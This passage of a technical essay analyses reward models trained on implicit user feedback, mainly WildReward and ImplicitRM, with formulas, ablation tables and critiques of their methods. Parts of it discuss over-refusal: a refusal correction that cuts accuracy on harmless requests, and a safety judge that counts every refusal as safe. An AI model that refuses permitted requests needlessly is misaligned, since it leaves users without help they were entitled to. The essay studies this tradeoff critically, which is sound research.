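Discarding the remaining neutral cases removes most of the log. It also removes failures that users didn't mention, and some users mention a much smaller share of their failures than others. Potts and Sudhof had language models rate users' skill and look for failures in about 21,000 English WildChat conversations, after excluding the Blockman chats and one viral template. They found signs of failure in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. Some failures were invisible, meaning that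 the conversation appeared to go well. These made up 22% of failures in the most skilled group and 86% in the least skilled group.

WildReward's complaints therefore probably come mostly from people who are good at using chatbots and who bring harder tasks. The contrast may be smaller than it appears in these figures, because Potts and Sudhof counted pushing back and refining a request as signs of skill, so their method was more likely to classify users who complain about failures as skilled.

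Peng and colleagues inspected 100 of the finished examples and saw little noise. They don't describe removing complaints about personal wishes from the training data, such as the request for a vegan recipe after a good recipe that wasn't vegan. For one of their test sets, though, two of them read the examples and removed such complaints.

### From categories to a score

Each of the 186,000 examples consists of the earlier conversation, the request, the response and a number from 1 to 4. The number comes from the user's follow-up message, which is never part of the reward model's input.

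The simplest way to use such numbers would be ordinary regression, in which a model predicts the number itself. That would treat the step from rejection to correction as exactly as large as the step from correction to positive engagement, and there is no reason to think it is. Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression instead. For each response, the model estimates three probabilities: that the category is above 1, that it is above 2, and that it is above 3. The loss adds up the errors on these three yes-or-no predictions:

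loss = −Σ [ I(y > k) × log P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) × log(1 − P(y > k)) ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

Here y is the true category, and I(y > k) is 1 if y is above k and 0 if it isn't. To score a response, the model adds the three probabilities to 1:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6, on a scale from 1 to 4. If the user's reaction was in category 3, then "above 1" and "above 2" are true and "above 3" is false, so the loss is −ln(0.9) − ln(0.6) − ln(1 − 0.1), or about 0.72. With the same probabilities, the loss would be about 1.13 if the true category were 2 and 3.32 if it were 1, because the loss is larger when the prediction is further off.

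The score is the average of the categories, weighted by the model's probability for each. If the probabilities of being above categories 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, then category 1 has a 10% chance, category 2 has 30%, category 3 has 50% and category 4 has 10%, so the score is 2.6.

The loss makes no assumption about the distance between categories, but taking this average reintroduces equal steps by counting each step up as one point. The score also hides disagreement between users. A response gets 2.5 if half of them would reject it outright and half would call it perfect, but it also gets 2.5 if half would correct it and the rest would show mild interest.

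A classifier with two categories can serve as a reward model, because its predicted chance of a good reaction is a score that can rank responses. Pang and colleagues used theirs to pick the best of 20 candidates. Peng and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that earlier two-category classifiers, such as those of Han and colleagues and Pang and colleagues, can't rank responses. Four categories may still work better than two, but Peng and colleagues report no version of WildReward trained on two categories or with ordinary regression, so it's unclear how much of its performance comes from the ordinal loss.

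Peng and colleagues made only one pass through the training data, in batches of 512 examples, for about 363 updates.

The released model's scoring scale is unclear. THU-KEG's *WildReward 8B*, the Tsinghua group's model card, describes five levels, with neutral in the middle, and scores from 1 to 5, whereas the paper has four categories and a top score of 4. Developers who want to reject every response below a fixed score would need to find out which scale the model uses.

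### What 572 labels change

To measure what the two repairs contribute, Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without them. They tested each version on RM-Bench, a benchmark where a reward model picks the better of two responses, so random guessing scores 50%. Two of its subsets cover safety, one with sensitive requests that should be refused and one with harmless requests that should be answered. The last column of this table is the unweighted average of the scores on these two subsets.

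| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Refusing is right | Answering is right | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With both repairs | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 81.2 |
| Without the added positives | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 77.5 | 72.9 |
| Without the refusal correction | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 28.5 | 97.0 | 62.8 |
| Without either | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 | 67.6 |

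Without the refusal correction, the model makes the right choice on sensitive requests 28.5% of the time, far below chance, because users' complaints have biased it against refusals. Developers can instruct paid annotators to prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous, but the feedback in a chat log comes from the user who was refused.

Correcting 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, raises the model's accuracy on sensitive requests to 90.4% but lowers its accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%. Peng and colleagues present the correction purely as an improvement and don't discuss this loss.

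The correction still looks worthwhile on average (81.2% against 62.8%), but a plain average gives equal weight to helping with dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. Developers may weigh these errors differently, since helping with a dangerous request can do more damage than a needless refusal in a public chatbot, while most users of a programming tool would only ever encounter needless refusals.

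So few labels probably matter so much because the data contain few refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the responses they examined. If Peng and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of WildChat, as Potts and Sudhof did, they would have had even fewer examples of a dangerous request followed by a proper refusal. What the reward model learns about refusals may then depend on a few hundred cases.

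The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the two repairs interact in a way that is hard to explain. The added positives have nothing to do with refusals, yet they raise accuracy on sensitive requests from 68.3% to 90.4% when the refusal correction is in place and lower it from 39.7% to 28.5% when it isn't. Peng and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so some of these swings may be chance. The direction of the refusal correction's effect is much more certain than its size, because the correction raises accuracy on sensitive requests in both comparisons, by 62 points with the added positives and by 29 without them.

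Outside safety, the repairs make little difference. The added positives raise scores by 2 or 3 points on chat and at most 2 on math, and all versions score within 1 point of each other on code.

The correction also depends on what gpt-oss-120b classifies as harmful. Peng and colleagues report that the model identifies justified refusals effectively, but they give no error rate. When WildReward favours a refusal, its score partly reflects gpt-oss-120b's standards, because that model determined which complaints to overrule.

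### Labels that no user gave

The refusal correction explicitly replaces the user's verdict with a language model's in a small number of cases, and the labeller's instructions may have had the same effect in many more.

Peng and colleagues ask the labeller to infer how satisfied the user was "based solely on the user's latest message". They require strong and explicit evidence, and they warn that people often ask follow-up questions even when dissatisfied. But they add an exception under the neutral category. If the message is unclear, the labeller may judge the quality of the response itself, choosing positive engagement if it is correct, helpful and well organised, neutral if it is average, and explicit rejection if it is misleading, wrong or unsafe. The labeller may not choose explicit satisfaction on this basis. They give "Okay, next question." as an example of an unclear message, which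 can be labelled neutral, positive or negative depending on the response before it.

A label from this exception records an LLM judge's opinion of the response, because the user's message doesn't express one.

It is unclear how often gpt-oss-120b used the exception, because the paper gives no count and the instructions contradict each other. The entry for positive engagement forbids that label unless the user shows clear positive emotion, so the labeller could have followed either that rule or the exception.

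The number of positives in the final data is somewhat suspicious. Peng and colleagues labelled a first sample of 10,000 follow-up messages with a simpler prompt, and found that 17% were negative and 1% positive. They report that adding the 12,310 positives from neighbouring turns enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies about 42,400 positives before this step and 54,800 after it, out of 186,000 examples.

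| Stage | Positives as a share of all non-neutral cases |
| --- | --- |
| First sample, three categories | about 6% |
| Full data, five categories | about 24% |
| After adding positives from neighbouring turns | about 29% |

The neighbouring turns account for only the last five points. Most of the increase happened when the labeller sorted the full data into five categories, and there are several possible causes:

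- Chance and rounding in the first sample. These can't explain much. If the true rate of positives were 1.5% and not 1%, the share would still be only about 8%.
- The change from one positive category to two. A labeller with two positive options may use them more often. However, the first prompt already counted a follow-up question with explicit approval or interest as positive, so the written definition hardly changed.
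- Removal of complaints to balance the data. Peng and colleagues did this for a test set but don't mention it for the training data.
- The exception for unclear messages. Neutral messages are so common that moving a small fraction of them would be enough.

The hand-written filters are not a candidate, because Peng and colleagues applied them before they drew the first sample.

By a rough calculation, positives could reach 24% of the non-neutral cases even if the labeller rarely used the exception. Of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 1,700 are negative, 100 positive and 8,200 neutral. Reaching 24% would take about 550 positives, so the labeller would need to move about 450 neutral cases, or one in 18, into positive engagement. If this were the whole explanation, about four-fifths of the positives before the neighbouring-turns step would be the labeller's own judgements, and these would make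 up nearly a fifth of the final dataset. The true share could be much lower if other causes contributed, and this estimate leaves out any unclear cases that the labeller moved to explicit rejection.

The manual checks don't settle the matter. Peng and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b because it had labelled 200 messages well, but it did so with the simpler prompt, which has no exception for unclear messages. Their inspection of 100 finished examples wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because a good response labelled as good looks correct whether the judgement came from the user or the labeller.

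The exception could also let templated traffic back into the data. A program that sends one translation request after another expresses no opinion, so its messages should count as neutral and be dropped. But if the labeller bases the label on the quality of the translation, the example can stay in the data as positive engagement.

The labels may still be good, because a capable judge may well be right more often than an annoyed user and can catch factual errors that the user missed. Peng and colleagues attribute WildReward's strong results on tests of factual correctness to users who complain about long but wrong answers. But a labeller that marks wrong answers as rejected would produce the same results, so they don't establish that user complaints are the cause. If the judge did this, WildReward would be, in part, a small model trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b, and developers could get the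 same kind of labels without any chat log by running the judge on responses to any set of prompts.

Peng and colleagues could easily check how often the quality of the response decided the label. They told the labeller to write a brief reason next to each category, so they could search those reasons if they kept them. They could also relabel the data without the exception, retrain, and compare the two reward models to see how much the labeller's own judgement contributes.

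## How can a reward model learn when silence does not mean dissatisfaction?

Peng and colleagues could discard neutral messages because they still had complaints to learn from. Clicks and copies give only positive signals, and the rest of the log is silence. If developers discarded the silent cases, a reward model could fit the remaining positive examples perfectly by giving every response the top score. Developers therefore have to use the silent cases, and the simplest way is the naive method, which counts silence as dislike. Han and colleagues did this with messages that received no heart.

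Treating silence as dissatisfaction is a mistake because a user may be delighted with a response and only read it. Some kinds of response are also rarely copied, however good they are. Wang and colleagues contrast factual questions, where people copy good answers into their notes, with open conversation, where they hardly copy anything.

Suppose that 80% of users like a chatbot's tax answers and 80% like its poems. Half of the pleased users copy the tax answer, but only one in twenty copies the poem. The copy rate is then 40% for tax answers and 4% for poems, and a naive reward model scores tax answers ten times as high as poems.

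The action propensity is the chance that a user leaves a visible signal. For pleased users, it is 0.5 for tax answers and 0.05 for poems. Selection bias is the distortion caused by differences in this propensity between responses. A low propensity does less damage if it is the same for all responses. If one pleased user in twenty copied either kind of response, both copy rates would be 4%, and the reward model would correctly rank them as equal.

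### Remedies from recommender systems

Recommender systems face a similar problem, because a user who didn't click on a film may never have seen it. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, treat the chance of a click as a product:

P(click) = P(the user saw the item) × P(the item is relevant to the user)

Earlier methods only partly solved this problem. Weighted matrix factorisation gives all clicks one weight and all non-clicks a lower one, so a film the user never saw counts the same as one the user ignored ten times. Exposure matrix factorisation estimates how likely the user was to see each item and gives little weight to items the user probably missed. It therefore learns mostly from popular items and predicts poorly for rare ones.

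Saito and colleagues use inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by its propensity:

loss = (Y/θ) × (loss if relevant) + (1 − Y/θ) × (loss if irrelevant)

Here Y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and θ is the propensity. If θ is 0.25, each click represents four users who would have liked the item, three of whom did not click. The loss counts the click as four relevant cases and minus three irrelevant ones. The minus three cancels out the three silent users, whom the loss wrongly counts as irrelevant. If θ is correct, the loss equals, on average, what developers would get from true relevance labels.

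Small propensities make this method unstable. A click with a propensity of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, so a few chance clicks can dominate training. Saito and colleagues set a minimum propensity, which reduces the instability but brings back some bias. They also had no true propensities for their real dataset of Yahoo song ratings, so they estimated them from each song's popularity. Their method beat exposure matrix factorisation by 20% on a standard measure of the top five recommendations. It did worse for rare songs when only the top recommendation counted, possibly because popularity is a crude guide to propensity.

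Chatbot developers can't use popularity in this way, since a chatbot usually writes each response once, for one user. That user has almost certainly seen the response, but only some pleased users do anything visible, and the log doesn't record which silent users were pleased.

Positive-unlabelled learning is the general name for learning from data in which some positive examples have a label and the rest could be positive or negative. Its standard assumption is that every positive example has the same chance, c, of getting a label. Then

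P(liked) = P(copied) / c

Dividing by the constant c corrects the scale but doesn't change the order, so even the naive method would rank responses correctly if it had enough data.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, let the chance that a positive example is labelled, called its propensity, depend on the example's features. In one of their illustrations, a medical record contains a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on the severity of the symptoms and on the patient's social and economic position. Their method fits a classifier and a propensity model together, alternating between estimating which unlabelled examples are positive and refitting both models to those estimates. On eight datasets whose labels they had partly hidden, it almost always beat methods that assume a constant propensity. However, they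 specified in advance which few attributes the propensity depended on.

### How ImplicitRM works

Wang and colleagues, a team from several universities and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, brought these ideas to reward models in a paper for the ICML conference in 2026. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies a response only if two things are true: the user likes it, and the user is in a position to act on that. With 1 for yes and 0 for no,

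copy = preference × action

This gives four groups, of which the log identifies only one.

| Group | Likes the response | Acts on liking it | What the log shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Silence |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Silence |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Silence |

The "negative and active" group contains users who would have copied a good answer but didn't get one. Their silence means dislike, but it looks the same as the silence of someone who enjoyed a poem and didn't copy it.

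ImplicitRM trains two small networks. The preference estimator gives p, the chance that the user likes the response, and becomes the reward model. The propensity estimator gives t, the chance that the user acts. The chance of a copy is p × t, so the chance of silence is 1 − pt, and each silent response belongs to the three silent groups with these probabilities:

- positive and passive: p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)
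- negative and active: (1 − p)t / (1 − pt)
- negative and passive: (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose that p is 0.6 and t is 0.3 for a response that the user didn't copy. The chance of silence is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82. The three group probabilities are 0.42/0.82, 0.12/0.82 and 0.28/0.82, or about 0.51, 0.15 and 0.34. ImplicitRM therefore counts the response as liked with a weight of 0.51 and disliked with a weight of 0.49, while the naive method would count it as liked with a weight of 0.

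Training repeats four steps on each batch of responses:

1. Estimate p and t for every response.
2. Compute the group probabilities.
3. Hold those probabilities fixed and update the preference estimator, using the total for the two positive groups as the weight for "liked".
4. Update the propensity estimator in the same way, using the total for the two active groups.

Holding the probabilities fixed matters because the preference estimator's output partly determines its own training targets. Bekker and colleagues had shown that a loss of this form falls to zero if the model rates everything as positive. Their alternating method used the same formula to weight unlabelled examples.

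### Results on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues simulated implicit feedback using three public datasets with explicit ratings, rather than a real log of copies. The datasets were HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality, as rated by GPT-4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). The researchers split each set of ratings at the median into liked and disliked, hid some of the "liked" labels to imitate silence, and trained ImplicitRM and 15 other methods on the resulting data. The test data kept all its labels.

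This table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The two variants are ablations, in which the team disabled one part of the method.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best rival | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |
| Variant: no silent response counts as liked | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
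| Variant: propensity estimator frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |

ImplicitRM beats the next-best method on each dataset by only 0.03 to 0.05, and Wang and colleagues give no error bars. The next-best method is NNPU on HelpSteer, SelectMix on UltraFeedback and LaGAM on PKU-SafeRLHF. By a different measure, average absolute error, four methods beat ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and two beat it on UltraFeedback.

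ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method grows as feedback becomes rarer. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.10 higher when 90% of liked responses drew a visible signal, and about 0.65 higher when only 10% did. In chatbot logs, the rate is probably closer to 10% or even lower, since few users press thumbs-up.

The ablation results are hard to reconcile with the description of the method. One variant sets the probability of "positive and passive" to zero, so every silent response counts as disliked with full weight, which is the naive loss. The two estimators share only a frozen language model, so nothing else in the method can affect the preference estimator, and this variant should score about the same as the naive baseline. Yet on UltraFeedback the variant scored 0.446 and the baseline scored 0.146. The text and the table label the two variants differently, but the other variant scored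 0.395, so swapping them wouldn't explain the gap. Either the variant or the baseline must have been trained in some way that the paper doesn't describe. Part of ImplicitRM's large lead over the naive method may have the same unknown cause.

By default, the frozen language model was FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model already trained on preference pairs. ImplicitRM trained only two small networks on top of it, so the main results show how well simulated copy actions can adapt a preference-trained model, but not that such actions could replace preference pairs.

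The team also tried general language models as the base, though only on PKU-SafeRLHF. With Qwen3-8B, R² rose from 0.479 for the naive method to 0.755 for ImplicitRM, and with Qwen3-32B it rose from 0.613 to 0.806. So the improvement doesn't require a base model already trained on preferences, at least on that dataset.

Wang and colleagues report no model trained on the full explicit labels, though they had those labels and needed only to train the same small network on them. The comparison would have shown how much the missing feedback reduces accuracy. Saito and colleagues and Bekker and colleagues both included such a comparison. Without it, ImplicitRM's R² of 0.311 on HelpSteer could mean that the method lost most of the information in the labels, or that no method could predict helpfulness much better from these features.

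### Training a policy for safety

To test practical use, the team trained reward models on the simulated PKU-SafeRLHF data and used them to train two policies. They trained the policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to one prompt and favours those above the group's average. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, then labelled each policy's responses to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

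| Policy and benchmark | Naive | Best rival | ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 83.8 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, StrongReject | 90.1 | 94.4 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WildGuardMix | 76.5 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, HarmBench | 90.8 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, StrongReject | 92.2 | 95.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildGuardMix | 80.9 | 87.0 | 89.7 |

ImplicitRM comes first in all six rows, which is stronger evidence than the margin in any one row. But the team gives no scores for the policies before training, so it is unclear how much any of the reward models helped. The judge's instructions count every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would score 100%. The team didn't test whether its policies still answered harmless requests, which is a concern given how much accuracy WildReward lost on such requests after its refusal correction.

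These results also depend on an unrealistic simulated user. The data counts a response as "liked" if its severity of harm is low, so the simulated user copies safe answers and ignores dangerous ones. A real user who asks how to hide malware from antivirus software would be more likely to copy the dangerous answer. ImplicitRM trained on that person's copies would learn to favor dangerous answers, because the method takes every copy as proof of a good response. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that positive signals can be noisy, but they mention only accidents such as misclicks.

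### Did the simulation contain selection bias?

The case for ImplicitRM depends on propensities (the chances that users act on a response) differing between kinds of response, but Wang and colleagues did not simulate such differences. They made the chance of an action depend only on whether the response was liked, then hid or revealed "liked" labels at random until they reached the share they wanted. A liked poem and a liked tax answer therefore had the same chance of being copied.

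Standard positive-unlabelled learning assumes this constant propensity. The paper attributes the standard methods' weaker scores to selection bias that violates the assumption, but the assumption holds in the simulated data, so ImplicitRM's small lead over them must have some other cause.

The same problem affects the variant with the frozen propensity estimator. The team concludes from its lower score that propensities vary between responses. But the propensity affects the log only for liked responses, and here it is the same for all of them. The variant more likely scored lower because its estimator was frozen at the wrong level.

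When the propensity is constant, R² also exaggerates the proposed method's advantage over the naive one. If users copy half of all the responses they like, the naive method's estimates will be about half as large as they should be. That lowers R² a great deal but doesn't change the order of the responses, which is what matters for best-of-N selection. The team reports no measure of ranking. The naive method did lead to worse policies in the safety tests, so its estimates may be wrong in more than scale, but those tests compare it with the same puzzling baseline.

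### Is ImplicitRM unbiased?

Wang and colleagues call their reward models unbiased because they prove that, if the group probabilities are the true ones, the preference estimator's loss equals, on average, the loss from true preference labels. The proof is correct, but computing the true group probabilities requires the true p, which the reward model is supposed to learn. Inverse propensity weighting requires only the propensity, though developers seldom know that either.

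In practice, ImplicitRM uses its own estimates of p and t, and we can check only their product against the log. For a silent response, the slope of ImplicitRM's loss with respect to p is t/(1 − pt) when the weights are held fixed. This is also the slope of −log(1 − pt), the loss of an ordinary model that predicts copies with probability p × t. The slopes also match for copied responses, and with respect to t. ImplicitRM is therefore trained exactly like a model that fits p × t to the record of copies, apart from a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero.

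All pairs of estimates with the same product therefore fit the log equally well. Here are four explanations for an 18% copy rate.

| Preference (p) | Propensity (t) | Copy rate | Weight of a silent response as liked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

In each explanation, the weights average out to the same preference that was used to compute them. In the second row, 18% of responses count as liked with a weight of 1 and 82% with a weight of 0.51, for an average of 0.60, the preference in that row. The last row is the naive method, so the log alone gives no reason to prefer ImplicitRM's answer to the naive one.

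Researchers knew of this problem before ImplicitRM. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) point out that preference and propensity can't be separated in general, because only their product is observable. They prove that the two can be separated if both follow a logistic curve (a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of the features). Even then, the data don't determine which curve is which.

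ImplicitRM has this ambiguity in full, because its two estimators have the same inputs and structure, and swapping them leaves the fit unchanged. If they started training with identical weights, they would stay identical, and both would move towards the square root of the copy rate, or 0.42 in the example. Only their different starting weights distinguish them. The high R² on PKU-SafeRLHF shows that the preference estimator can end up close to the truth on simulated data, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Developers with a real log couldn't check whether their preference estimator was close to the truth, because computing R² requires explicit labels.

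### What would separate preference from propensity?

One way is to limit what the propensity can depend on. Bekker and colleagues argue that it must depend on fewer attributes than the preference does. For instance, developers might assume that the propensity depends only on the type of task. All tax answers would then have the same propensity, so their copy rates would rank them correctly against each other.

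Comparing tax answers with poems requires another assumption, such as that each type includes some responses nearly everyone likes. Under that assumption, if users copy the best tax answers 50% of the time and the best poems 5% of the time, those rates are the two propensities. Propensity can also vary within a type. People may copy a table more readily than a paragraph with the same content, and a reward model trained without correcting for this would favour tables.

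Search engines can learn about propensity by showing the same result in different positions. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can recover relevance from clicks, up to a constant factor, only if shared results link all the positions, directly or through other positions. Without those links, a model can fit the clicks perfectly while rating every result as equally relevant. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) finds that if each result stays in one position, results with overlapping features can link the positions instead.

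Developers could imitate this by giving a random half of a chatbot's users a more prominent copy button. If the button doubled the copy rate of the same responses, they could correct for its effect elsewhere. But they can't present the same response as both a poem and a tax answer, so the experiment wouldn't measure how much less willing people are to copy poems than tax answers.

To estimate how often pleased users copy a response, developers could ask a random sample of users whether they liked it. If 80% like the poems and 4% copy them, the propensity among pleased users is 0.04/0.80, or 5%. This estimate may be biased, since users who answer may differ from those who don't. The survey also reintroduces some of the explicit feedback that ImplicitRM was meant to replace, though a few hundred answers for each type of task might be enough.

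## What can single reactions teach that preference pairs cannot, and the reverse?

Suppose every user reacted honestly to every response, and 90% liked a chatbot's poems while 60% liked its tax answers. The poems might be better, or people might just be easier to please with a poem, and reactions to single responses don't separate these explanations. Preference pairs avoid this confusion because both responses answer the same prompt, but for the same reason they can't show whether the poems are better than the tax answers.

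### Why pairs leave the level open

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an older form of the Bradley-Terry model alongside the usual one. In the older form, each response has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The score is the logarithm of the strength. Doubling both strengths leaves that probability unchanged.

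Likewise, adding any function f of the prompt x to every score leaves the differences unchanged:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The new scores therefore fit the preference pairs exactly as well as the old ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition. Since f can take a different value for each prompt, a dataset with 100,000 prompts leaves 100,000 constants undetermined.

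A reward model trained on preference pairs gives every response a score, but annotators' choices don't correct the overall level of the scores on each prompt. That level depends on the network's starting weights and on how it generalises between prompts. Two reward models could therefore rank every pair of responses to the same prompt identically and still differ on which of two prompts received the better response.

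Preference pairs give the gap between two scores a fixed meaning, because a gap of 1 always means that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the assumptions this depends on. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, whatever the prompt. An annotator who is generous to every response adds the same amount to both values, so the bias cancels. One who likes short answers adds more to the shorter response, and the model treats that as noise. If annotators choose more erratically on hard prompts, the fitted gaps for those prompts will be too small.

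Sun and colleagues also prove that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model recovers the true reward "up to an additive constant". Their error bound covers only the kind of pairs the model was trained on. In ordinary data, both responses in a pair share a prompt, so each prompt has its own constant.

Preference pairs don't show when both responses are bad. An annotator who sees two useless answers still picks one, and the loss treats that answer just like the better of two excellent answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that developers therefore can't easily set a score above which they would trust a response.

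### What a single reaction contains

A simple model shows what goes into a user's reaction. Neither this form of the model nor the calculations based on it come from the papers cited here.

logit P(positive) = a(prompt) + b(prompt, response) + c(user)

The logit is log(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid, so the chance of a positive reaction is the sigmoid of the sum. The prompt effect, a, is higher for requests that are easy to satisfy. The response's contribution, b, measures how much better or worse the response is than a typical one to that prompt, and c is higher for users who are easily pleased.

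For example, an easy request might have a = 2 and a hard one a = −1. Each has a better and a weaker response, and the user is average (c = 0).

| Request and response | a + b | Users pleased | Users who prefer it to the other response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, better (b = +0.5) | 2.5 | 92% | 73% |
| Easy, weaker (b = −0.5) | 1.5 | 82% | 27% |
| Hard, better (b = +1) | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard, weaker (b = −1) | −2 | 12% | 12% |

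The weaker answer to the easy request pleases 82% of users, and the better answer to the hard one pleases 50%. A reward model that predicted reactions perfectly would therefore rank a below-average response higher than an above-average one.

The last column follows from the same equation. Suppose one user reacts separately to both responses, and exactly one of the reactions is positive. If the reactions are otherwise independent, the chance that the positive one went to A is

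e^(a + b(A) + c) / [e^(a + b(A) + c) + e^(a + b(B) + c)] = sigmoid(b(A) − b(B))

Both a and c cancel, which leaves the Bradley-Terry formula. So one person's reactions to two responses contain the same kind of information as a preference pair. A chat log usually has one response to each prompt and one user's reaction to it, so a and c don't cancel. The reward model can learn b only by comparing similar prompts that received different responses.

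This gives the model little incentive to learn about responses. Suppose the four cases in the table are equally common. A model that always predicts the overall rate of 59% has an average loss of 0.68. A model that reads only the request predicts 87% for the easy one and 31% for the hard one, and its loss is 0.50. A perfect model's loss is 0.45, so reading the request alone achieves 77% of the possible improvement. The request-only model and the perfect model are equally accurate at guessing whether the reaction will be positive, at 78%.

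Preference pairs keep a reward model from relying on the prompt alone, because a model that did so would give both responses the same score and predict a 50% chance that either is preferred. Developers can also choose what a pair tests, whereas a chat log contains only what the chatbot wrote. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, the rejected response can come from the same policy, an earlier version of it, a deliberately adversarial generator or a human writer, and that choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

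The shortcut also complicates testing. Peng and colleagues test whether WildReward can predict if a user reacted well or badly, and treat success as evidence that its scores mean the same thing across prompts. But a model could do well on this test mostly by recognising which requests tend to go badly.

### When users differ

An easily pleased user with c = 1.5 would like the weaker answer to the easy request 95% of the time, compared with 50% for a demanding user with c = −1.5. Chang and colleagues found similar differences among their online workers.

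If users were spread randomly across requests, these differences would mostly average out in a large log. That may be part of why Peng and colleagues got better reward models from datasets with more users but the same number of examples. But users choose their own requests. Potts and Sudhof found that skilled users bring harder tasks and are more likely to mention failures, so their strictness is hard to separate from the difficulty of their requests.

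The problem is worse when stricter users tend to get a particular kind of response. Suppose paying customers get a stronger chatbot and complain more readily because they are paying. A reward model trained on that log could learn to give the stronger chatbot's style lower scores. The error would then be in b, and comparing responses to the same prompt wouldn't remove it.

The equation also leaves out reactions that depend on the combination of user and response, such as the complaint about a pasta recipe that wasn't vegan. Pairs don't cancel these either, since a vegan annotator may prefer the vegan recipe. Both kinds of data need many people for such tastes to average out.

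### Which uses need a common scale?

Cross-query comparability means that equal scores indicate equal quality on different prompts. Many uses of a reward model don't require it, including best-of-N selection and online DPO, which compare only responses to the same prompt. Those responses all have the same a, so their ranking depends only on b.

Reinforcement learning that subtracts each prompt's average score, as GRPO does, also cancels the prompt effect if the scores are logits. WildReward's score is calculated from probabilities, and the prompt effect pushes these closer together near the ends of the scale. In the example, the two responses to the easy request differ by 11 percentage points and the two to the hard request by 38. Subtracting the average keeps the order but gives the hard request larger rewards and penalties. Some algorithms also divide by the spread of the scores, which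 makes the rewards and penalties more similar in size across prompts.

If a reward term that depends only on the prompt is not subtracted, the best policy stays the same, but training is noisier because rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the response.

However, cancelling the prompt effect a when using the scores doesn't correct errors it caused in training. Creative requests receive disproportionate praise in WildChat, so a reward model trained on that log might learn that flowery language predicts praise. If it then scores eight answers to a tax question, the prompt effect is the same for all eight, but the most flowery answer may still score highest. More data helps only if the log includes both plain and flowery answers to similar requests.

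Other uses do need a common scale:

- **Quality thresholds.** A developer might show a response only if its score is high enough. In the example, a cutoff at 60% of users pleased accepts both answers to the easy request and rejects both answers to the hard one. With a reward model trained on pairs, the result depends on constants that the data never fixed.
- **Filtering logs for training data.** The same cutoff would keep the weaker easy answer and discard the better hard one. A policy trained on the result would see few examples of hard requests.
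- **Routing.** A cheap model answers first, and an expensive one takes over if the score is low. A score that includes the prompt effect sends hard requests to the expensive model, which is sensible if it does better on them and wasteful if no model can satisfy the user.

Routing depends on how much better the expensive model's answer would be, which is a difference between two responses to one prompt. Preference pairs can measure that difference, but not how many more users the better answer would please. A gap of 1 raises the share of users pleased by 11 percentage points on the easy request, where most users are already pleased, and by 24 points on a request with a = 0.

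Whether the prompt effect is an error depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know where its chatbot disappoints people should include it, because users who ask hard questions are less satisfied. But reactions put responses on a common scale of satisfaction, not quality, so they don't provide cross-query comparability in the strict sense. Subtracting the average for each prompt doesn't provide it either, because a response with b = +1 is better than the typical response to that prompt but could still be wrong.

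### How the training losses are related

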